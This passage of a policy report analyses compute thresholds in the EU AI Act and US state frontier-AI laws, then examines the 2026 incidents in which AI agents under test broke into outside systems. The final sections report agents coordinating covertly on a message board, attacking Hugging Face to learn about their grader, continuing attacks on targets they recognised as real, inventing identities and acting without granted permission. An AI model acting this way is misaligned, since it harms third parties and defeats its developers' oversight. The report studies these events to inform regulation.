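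The one-third rule spares thousands of small businesses that adapt models for their own use. But it may also exempt the most worrying modifications. Removing a model's safety restrictions, for example, can take far less than a third of the original compute. The original developer keeps its duties, but it may never see what others do with a model they have downloaded.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

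Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the standard defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute is related to capability, that developers can measure it before training ends and that outsiders can check it. They accepted that it is an imperfect guide to risk, so they wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would be evaluated more closely, and the results would determine what precautions its developer had to take.

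The threshold can flag a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. In Europe, the developer of a wrongly flagged model has to do some paperwork and testing, and can contest the decision. Under the American bill, the same mistake would stop the project, so the same threshold needs a much stronger justification there. The right to contest doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which the Commission can cover only by designating them.

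Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, was more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed out that small new models often outperformed much larger old ones, because developers had found better data and training methods. The relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, so she expected fixed thresholds to fail. If governments used thresholds at all, she wanted them to be updated as the technology changed and to combine compute with other measures of risk. The Act allows both changes, but the compute threshold had not changed by July 2026.

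In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) advised governments to make sparing use of technical proxies such as a model's size or compute. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code, and each use has different dangers. A rule for the whole model has to ignore these differences and rely on the proxies. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate what people use AI for and how it affects others.

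They also warn that developers may redesign their products to avoid a technical rule. When European law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA, seed companies turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. An AI developer could similarly look for ways to get more capability from less of the compute that counts toward the threshold. Developers would probably do much of this work even without a threshold, because it also saves money.

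Their worry that a compute threshold could cover harmless climate models has little force against the EU, because the Commission's guidelines exclude specialised models of that kind. Their opposite worry, that a threshold misses harmful systems which need little computing, does apply.

Wang and colleagues would still allow a technical proxy on three conditions:

- A rule based on uses or effects would be impractical.
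- The risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

The systemic-risk rules probably meet the first condition where the risk is a loss of human control, because a model that escapes from a laboratory has no customer whose use the law could regulate. Whether they meet the second condition is disputed. The third is easier for the EU to meet than for a government that wants a ban.

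For biological weapons, Wang and colleagues suggest looking beyond the model. Someone with a dangerous design still needs materials, equipment and skill, so a government can screen orders placed with suppliers and license laboratories. These controls work even if the design came from a model below the threshold. They admit that AI might weaken the controls, for example by finding a recipe that uses unregulated ingredients.

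Critics of compute often propose measuring capability directly, but that also has problems. Wang and colleagues note that benchmark scores are often a poor guide to how a model performs on real tasks. Leicht adds that a developer could train a model to do badly on a test that triggers regulation. Compute is much harder to fake, because a large training run leaves records of chips and electricity. The two measures probably work best in sequence, with regulators using compute to choose which models to test and then using the results to decide what the developer must do.

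### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine developers for neglecting them. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

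The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Others, mainly about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

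In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents that summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, thought that some companies' warnings about human extinction might be marketing. But she said that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not sell it, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

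KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that both companies had replied by November 24. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

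The case may depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market, and some lawyers conclude that the incidents fall outside the law. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts part of this argument, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market.

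On that reading, the duty to prevent an escape would begin only after the escape, which would defeat much of the purpose of an advance restriction. Bloomberg's sources describe a more useful theory, that the companies may have failed to assess risks properly during their internal research. Article 55 supports this theory because it covers risks from development. The Commission's guidelines also support it because they treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run until after its release.

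That theory is easier to apply to a model that the company later sells than to one it keeps for itself, and people who fear a loss of control worry about both. The Commission's FAQ counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, including those essential to providing a service to customers. On this basis, the Act might cover a developer that used an unreleased model to build its next commercial one, though the developer would presumably reply that this was research. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

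## American state laws on AI models, developers and uses

In 2024 California nearly enacted a law that would have let the state block the release of a dangerous AI model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if the computing cost more than $100 million.

The cost test kept the bill from covering ordinary models as computing got cheaper. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. If the rent fell to $1 an hour, the same training run would cost about $70 million and fall below the bill's cost threshold, although the model would be just as dangerous.

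Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down fully, and write a safety protocol that included tests. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, for example from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. The prohibition covered most internal uses too, so a company could not have used such a model to write its own software.

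An earlier draft of the California bill was based more directly on capability. According to Foley's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, it would have required developers to determine whether a model had a "hazardous capability" or came close to having one. The final bill was based on risk instead and let developers take safeguards into account, so it might have allowed them to release a model that could hack but reliably refused to.

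### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of where people used them, whether they made critical decisions or whether they handled sensitive data. He said large models would face strict standards even for "the most basic functions". He added that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

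These complaints imply different remedies. If small models are dangerous too, the obvious remedy is to extend the bill to them rather than veto it. The objection about place of use is reasonable for systems that approve loans, but weaker for the harms in the bill, because someone could ask for help with a nerve agent at home, which no regulator would list as a high-risk environment. The complaint about basic functions also overstates the burden, because the bill's duties applied to the model as a whole and a developer would not have had to repeat them for each function.

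Newsom agreed with acting early, writing that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms it covered, such as shutting down the electric grid. That shows intent, but Wiener also needed evidence that large models would make these harms much easier to cause.

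### The laws that followed

In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. Companies above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

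In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill covering companies that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training compute. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version in December after pressure from the technology industry. California's wording replaced much of the text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026. They take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

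Illinois went further than either state with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the law's yearly outside audit as the main addition.

| Law | Trigger | Main demands | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Shutdown ability, safety protocol, yearly audit | Yes, if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
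| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement | Only if a large developer has not filed the statement or paid its share of costs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to New York, with a yearly audit from 2028 | Same as New York |

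The three enacted laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In that incident, a model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evade control. The laws' duties apply before any such incident has occurred, so they restrict AI in advance, though only mildly.

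In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This rule resembles a licence, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires only details such as the company's offices, major owners and contacts, so a company can complete the statement truthfully however dangerous its model is. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford.

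A developer's own framework may restrict it more than the law itself does. If the framework rules out releasing a model above some level of capability, releasing one breaks the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation in New York or Illinois. But the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws therefore make developers' promises partly enforceable, which also gives developers a reason to word them vaguely.

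The Illinois audit is similarly limited to checking compliance, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. Auditors cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and their pay cannot depend on what they find. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from disclosure to verification. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent duty in California or New York.

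The rules on reporting incidents also leave a gap. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape that hurt nobody might still count if, for instance, the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. But developers might not have to report a harmless escape through a badly configured firewall, although regulators would learn a good deal from it.

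### The case for regulating uses

The RAISE Act doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on other people's models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A hospital that uses someone else's model to set drug doses therefore has no duties under it. People who favour use-based rules would regulate the hospital first.

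They argue that harm depends heavily on context. A model that leaves a detail out of a news summary wastes a reader's time, but one that leaves an allergy out of a medical record could kill the patient. A hospital safety rule would protect the patient whether the model took 10²² or 10²⁶ operations to train.

They also point out, as Raus does, that fraud and hacking are already crimes. General-purpose tools have mostly good uses, and punishing the fraudster leaves everyone else free to use the same model for accounting or homework.

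Use-based rules are not always lighter than rules on developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, loans and other services. A business might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because algorithms there influence who sees the advertisement. Careful drafting could fix that problem, but a law that covers every important use will still affect far more businesses than one that covers a few developers.

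### What rules on use can miss

Rules on use work best when someone chooses the use. An AI agent told to increase a company's sales might write advertisements, change the website's code or break into a competitor's customer database. If it broke in, no one would have chosen that use, even though the company set the goal. A model could also learn to deceive its developer during training, before it has any users. The blogger thezvi argues in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that a developer who releases an unsafe system has no way to enforce limits on its users, let alone on the system itself. This is largely true once people have downloaded the weights, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers can close users' accounts.

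A developer may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a company has $10 billion in assets, and its model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is $100 million. A $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth buying for society, but it would cost the company ten times the expected liability it removed. Legislatures could require insurance, but insurers also have limited funds.

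SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the first penalty could have been at most $10 million, or 2% of the bill's $500 million threshold for critical property damage. The state could also have sought damages, but collecting them would have depended on the company having the money. The bill's safety duties and its ban on risky releases were therefore more important than its fines.

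Prosecution may also come too late, because a large enough catastrophe could leave no courts to provide a remedy. The threat of prison does not deter a model that acts without instructions. These are good reasons for some duties before release, but only for harms that are very large or hard to reverse. A court can still order a remedy after a biased loan decision or a fake invoice.

### Regulating large developers

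Ball, a policy analyst, and Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, propose regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced AI. Their sample law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. They leave open what these companies would have to do, which could range from publishing information to accepting inspections like those at nuclear power stations.

Their case against a compute trigger starts with o1, an early example of a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI first released it in September 2024, the month of the veto. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover. Measuring training compute was also getting harder. Regulators would have to decide, for example, whether to count failed training runs, or whether to cover a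 cheap model because an expensive one had designed it.

A trigger based directly on dangerous capabilities does not rely on a proxy but, like the Sanders and Casar bill, it gives developers a reason to avoid tests that could reveal those capabilities. Capabilities are also especially hard to measure during training, when some of the danger arises.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks do not come from any single model. A developer might have a highly autonomous model without secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge. Each might pass its safety test, but the two could be dangerous together. A company could also fail to stop a spy from stealing an important training method, which a foreign government could then use to build its own models.

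Supporters of company-wide AI rules compare AI companies to banks. American regulators often supervise a financial institution as a whole, because a failure in its procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. They usually approve drugs one at a time, since a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it is made. An AI model that millions of people use is more like the financial product, because attackers keep finding new ways past its safeguards. A company-wide rule could require companies to report any dangerous new abilities every few months, so regulators would not have to decide whether an update counted as a new model.

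The proposal still partly treats capability as a hazard, because its sample law counts only research aimed at models with broad abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company that spent $2 billion on software for recognising faces would not be covered, but one that spent the same amount on a general assistant would be.

The proposal bases its trigger on what a company is attempting, as measured by its spending, rather than on what a model can do. This has some advantages. The company's accounts show its spending, and discovering a dangerous ability would not change whether the law applied. The proposal also doesn't ban any level of intelligence, so it would be hard to argue that it makes intelligence a crime. But spending is also a proxy. The law would exempt a firm that spent $200 million on a very dangerous hacking model but cover one that spent $1.5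 billion on a mediocre chatbot.

Ball and Ramakrishnan deal well with the possibility that a company might evade regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts can already treat related companies as one, and the trick would be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer to dangerous abilities spreading to many small developers. Their approach is therefore most useful while the most dangerous models come from a few rich companies.

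The state laws already combine two triggers, using training compute to determine whether a company is a frontier developer and revenue to determine whether it has the fuller duties. But revenue is a worse trigger than research spending for anyone worried about a loss of control, because a model can escape from a company that has no customers. A laboratory could raise $10 billion from investors, train an extremely capable model and sell nothing. It would then owe no safety framework or audit unless it had an affiliate with high revenue.

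### Montana's right to compute

Montana's law starts from the presumption that people may use computers as they like unless the government can justify stopping them. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects the private ownership and use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes. Any restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". In practice, the government has to show three things:

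- The interest is of the highest order in protecting the public.
- The restriction is needed to serve it, and no less restrictive measure would do.
- The restriction does not reach much further than the danger.

This standard resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test that American courts apply to laws limiting constitutional rights. The law's protection is also broad, because computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and analogue tools that help with any form of computation.

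The Act lists interests that count as compelling, including preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and stopping nuisances from data centres. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could add the prevention of mass casualties. An earlier draft from the Montana Legislature limited the government to interests in public health or safety. The final Act dropped those words, which made room for interests that may have nothing to do with health, such as preventing fraud.

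The Act also contains one AI regulation, which requires anyone who lets certain AI systems control critical infrastructure, such as a power station, to write a risk management policy. The original bill would have required a way to shut the system down. The final version replaced that with the policy, which operators don't have to write until they have started using the system.

The reporting rules in SB 53 would probably pass Montana's test if Montana adopted them. They leave companies free to train and use models, so many of them might not count as restrictions. New York's disclosure statement restricts use, because a large developer cannot legally operate without one. The burden is small, although a court might question how listing shareholders helps prevent a catastrophe. The Illinois audit would have a fair chance of passing, since outside checks are much less restrictive than a ban.

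SB 1047's ban on risky releases is more doubtful. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, and a ban limited to unreasonable risks is fairly narrow. But a developer would argue that audits and reports could prevent the same harm, and that nobody had demonstrated the danger. The state would need evidence about the particular model, such as tests showing that it gave novices working instructions for a weapon. A state ban on every model above a compute threshold would very likely fail, because it would also block harmless models.

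The word "demonstrably" therefore matters most for advance restrictions. As with the test in *Junger v. Daley*, the state could probably use capability tests to justify acting early against known dangers such as hacking, but would find it harder to act on a theory about future superintelligence.

The right is weaker than the guarantee described in *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, by the James Madison Institute, a think tank that supports the idea. The Act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it or pass a specific exception. It protects only lawful purposes, so the state could argue that a new criminal ban makes the purpose unlawful and avoids the test altogether. Courts would probably resist that reading, since it would leave the Act with almost no effect. The Act also binds only Montana's state and local governments and does not override federal law,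 so the criminal ban that Sanders and Casar propose would still apply in Montana.

### Attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws, so far with little success. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress would have to override the law, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

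Hochul and Pritzker signed AI laws after the order. At the Illinois signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Springfield Business Journal. Daniel Didech, the Illinois law's House sponsor, told reporters that governments had responded to earlier technologies, such as cars and air travel, with safeguards instead of bans, the Daily Herald reported.

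Companies can reasonably complain that an incident affecting users in several states can require several reports with different deadlines. The newer laws partly address this problem. New York can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois offers a broader exemption but requires the federal rule to include independent audits, so a federal law that required only disclosure would not qualify. Illinois also bars its cities from regulating frontier models, so developers there do not face separate local rules.

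## The AI agent break-ins of 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems and took passwords, private data and source code. Nobody had told them to attack those organisations. Rules on hacking by AI agents would therefore no longer come before harm is shown, but a ban on superintelligence still would, because none of the break-ins is known to have killed anyone or led to a permanent loss of control.

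People disagree about what the incidents justify partly because they blame different causes:

| Cause | Remedy it supports |
|---|---|
| The agents were capable enough to break in | Limits on building such models, or stricter containment once tests find the ability |
| The agents tended to exceed their instructions | Changes to training, tests of behaviour, withdrawal of models that fail |
| People set up the test badly | Security standards, monitoring and outside checks of test environments |

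### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks a model to attack a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

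OpenAI's technical report says that between July 10 and 13 the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached a released product. On July 19, agents running on another unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to take control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

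Capability clearly contributed, since the agents escaped by finding flaws unknown to the software's makers. Wijk and colleagues also think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even over a long run. A regulator who tested one agent at a time might therefore have underestimated what the model could do.

The agents' propensity to exceed instructions is the best documented of the causes, because investigators could read the agents' chains of thought, the working text a model produces before it acts. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct answer without doing the task, but they believed an automated grader would read their records and disqualify them. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked. In a sample of 100 agents that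 joined at the busiest time, about 60 were mainly looking for these clues, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

The agents could have passed by submitting what they already had, because OpenAI's version of the benchmark checked only the answer and did not include the grader they expected.

Most of the agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused and another that vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The records are consistent with that, but an agent can exceed its instructions without wanting to cause damage.

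OpenAI traces this tendency partly to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such cheating increased during the training runs that contributed to the research model. OpenAI had also trained that model to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents, both of which are useful in ordinary work.

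The test itself was badly set up. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

- In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other in a shared software store, and an internal team noticed some of this activity.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to the message board, but they advised that the test need not stop.
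- On July 4, heavy use by the agents crashed the software store. OpenAI repaired it, cleared the old messages and resumed testing on July 7.

The agents had a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood why the message board mattered. The company connected its agents to the attack only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

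Better instructions might have prevented much of this. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave models the standard instructions and software from Codex, its coding product, and their tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This favours a much less burdensome remedy than a ban, although a thief who copied the model could leave the instructions out.

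The independent investigation has limits too. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the research model. OpenAI set the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The records were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. They found no sign that it had lied, but doubt they would have noticed if it had.

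### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, the company's AI model Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

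| Model | Outcome | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took a company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the system was real and continued, in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials taken from a security company | Suspected that the internet was real, then decided that it was a simulation |
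| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and surroundings. That description is fair for the research model, which had false information and stopped when it realised the truth. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company it had recognised as real. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

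Capability mattered less here than at Hugging Face. Claude got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, which much weaker models might also have exploited. OpenAI did not rate any of its models "Critical" for cyber capability until September, so a law with a similar threshold could have missed all of the summer's break-ins. Duties to check that a test is really offline and to monitor it while it runs would have applied to all of them.

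Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that carries out hundreds of thousands of runs should expect several such cases. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the breaches and learned of them only because Anthropic looked for them.

### The British institute's own incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem while testing other companies' models. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. Passages from the technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, describe 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, with 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and tried to win over the maintainer of a public project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows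 of no resulting harm.

This incident is better evidence of propensity than Anthropic's, because the agents had clearer instructions. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 cases, says the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off some safety filters. However, it is unclear how far Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people.

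The set-up still contributed, since an agent without internet access could not have contacted anyone. AISI, a government body that specialises in testing dangerous models, started its tests on July 25, four days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The risk was therefore public knowledge, but AISI allowed its agents to reach outsiders.

### Testing Astra in a simulation

In September AISI used a simulation to test how often models would attack software suppliers outside their assigned task. AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models, completing such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

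It is tempting to conclude that Astra is more than four times as inclined to break the rules. But a completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to succeed, so

share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × success rate of attempts.

Very different pairs of models could produce AISI's figures, as these invented numbers show:

| Explanation | Model | Runs with an attempt | Attempts that succeed | Runs with a completed attack |
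|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only skill differs | Astra | 30% | 97% | 29% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 21% | 6% |
| Only propensity differs | Astra | 32% | 90% | 29% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 90% | 6% |

Skill could explain the whole gap only if GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about a fifth as often as Astra when it tried. Separate tests suggest this is unlikely, at least for simple attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 100% success rate for Astra on short exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, against 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that difference carried over to AISI's simulation, Astra would still have made about four times as many attempts as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the two models differed more on Irregular's longer scenarios, which may be closer to what AISI tested.

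Skill can also affect whether a model attempts an attack, because a model cannot attempt one it has not identified. A more capable model might therefore break more rules even with the same disposition toward them.

The two models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's own honeypot test, where Astra never attacked the tempting targets. OpenAI's system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards, also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks.

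The results can all be correct, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. Improvements on a test inspired by the Hugging Face attack may not extend to attacks on software suppliers. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for omitting less flattering outside findings that appeared in the system card. In the tests behind those findings, Astra invented false identities and sometimes asked for permission, then continued without receiving it. A law triggered by a model's propensity to misbehave would therefore need several independent tests, since a developer could otherwise choose the one that its model passes.

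AISI ran its simulation without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and actions. The 29.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what Astra would do for an ordinary customer. It is more relevant to the risk inside a laboratory, where developers often test models without such protections, and to the risk from a stolen copy. A model might also behave differently if it recognised the simulation.

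### A warning or a security failure

Supporters of a ban see the Hugging Face attack as an early warning of what stronger systems might do, and the sponsors of bills to ban superintelligence have cited it. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for serious dangers, told his staff to remember it as the "first true AI safety incident". The same article reports that every model in an AISI study cheated at least sometimes on cybersecurity tests, so the tendency is not limited to one company.

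The facts support part of this reading. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack that many of them recognised as improper, and their developer did not notice for more than a week. But the agents had the narrow aim of passing a test, and some deliberately ruined their own chances so that they could gather information for the others. When Hugging Face revoked their access on July 13, some of the remaining agents waited for it to return. The prediction that a stronger system would be impossible to shut out needs further argument, because Hugging Face did shut these agents out.

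Critics such as Raus see the break-ins as computer crimes and poor security, which they say existing law can handle. Hugging Face did report the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A prosecution would be difficult because the main American hacking law generally requires intentional access, and OpenAI's staff did not intend the attack.

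A victim could still sue a developer for carelessness, but only if the victim knew about the break-in. A duty to monitor tests and notify victims would fill this gap in existing law. The Decoder reports that METR, in a related proposal, wants companies to log these incidents and let independent researchers investigate what caused the most serious ones.

Critics are right that basic precautions would have prevented most of the damage. A ban limited to superintelligence would not have helped, because nobody has shown that any of these models was superintelligent. The American bill would have covered the models only through its provisions on precursor traits.

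However, the critics' remedy relies on people setting up tests correctly, and three organisations failed to do so within a few months. More capable agents will also find smaller mistakes. A developer could run its riskiest tests on computers with no outside connection, which would make an escape much harder but the test less realistic.

### What the companies restricted

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and stopped all training and use of the research model by July 25. It locked away the model's weights, but on July 29 it found and shut down another version from the same family. Barnett argues that nobody can reliably recall a dangerous model. In this case, OpenAI needed extra days to account for one even though it had never left the company.

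Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on July 23. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records that the company also temporarily halted some training and strengthened its security. OpenAI announced a two-week training pause in August.

OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had evaded network restrictions on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

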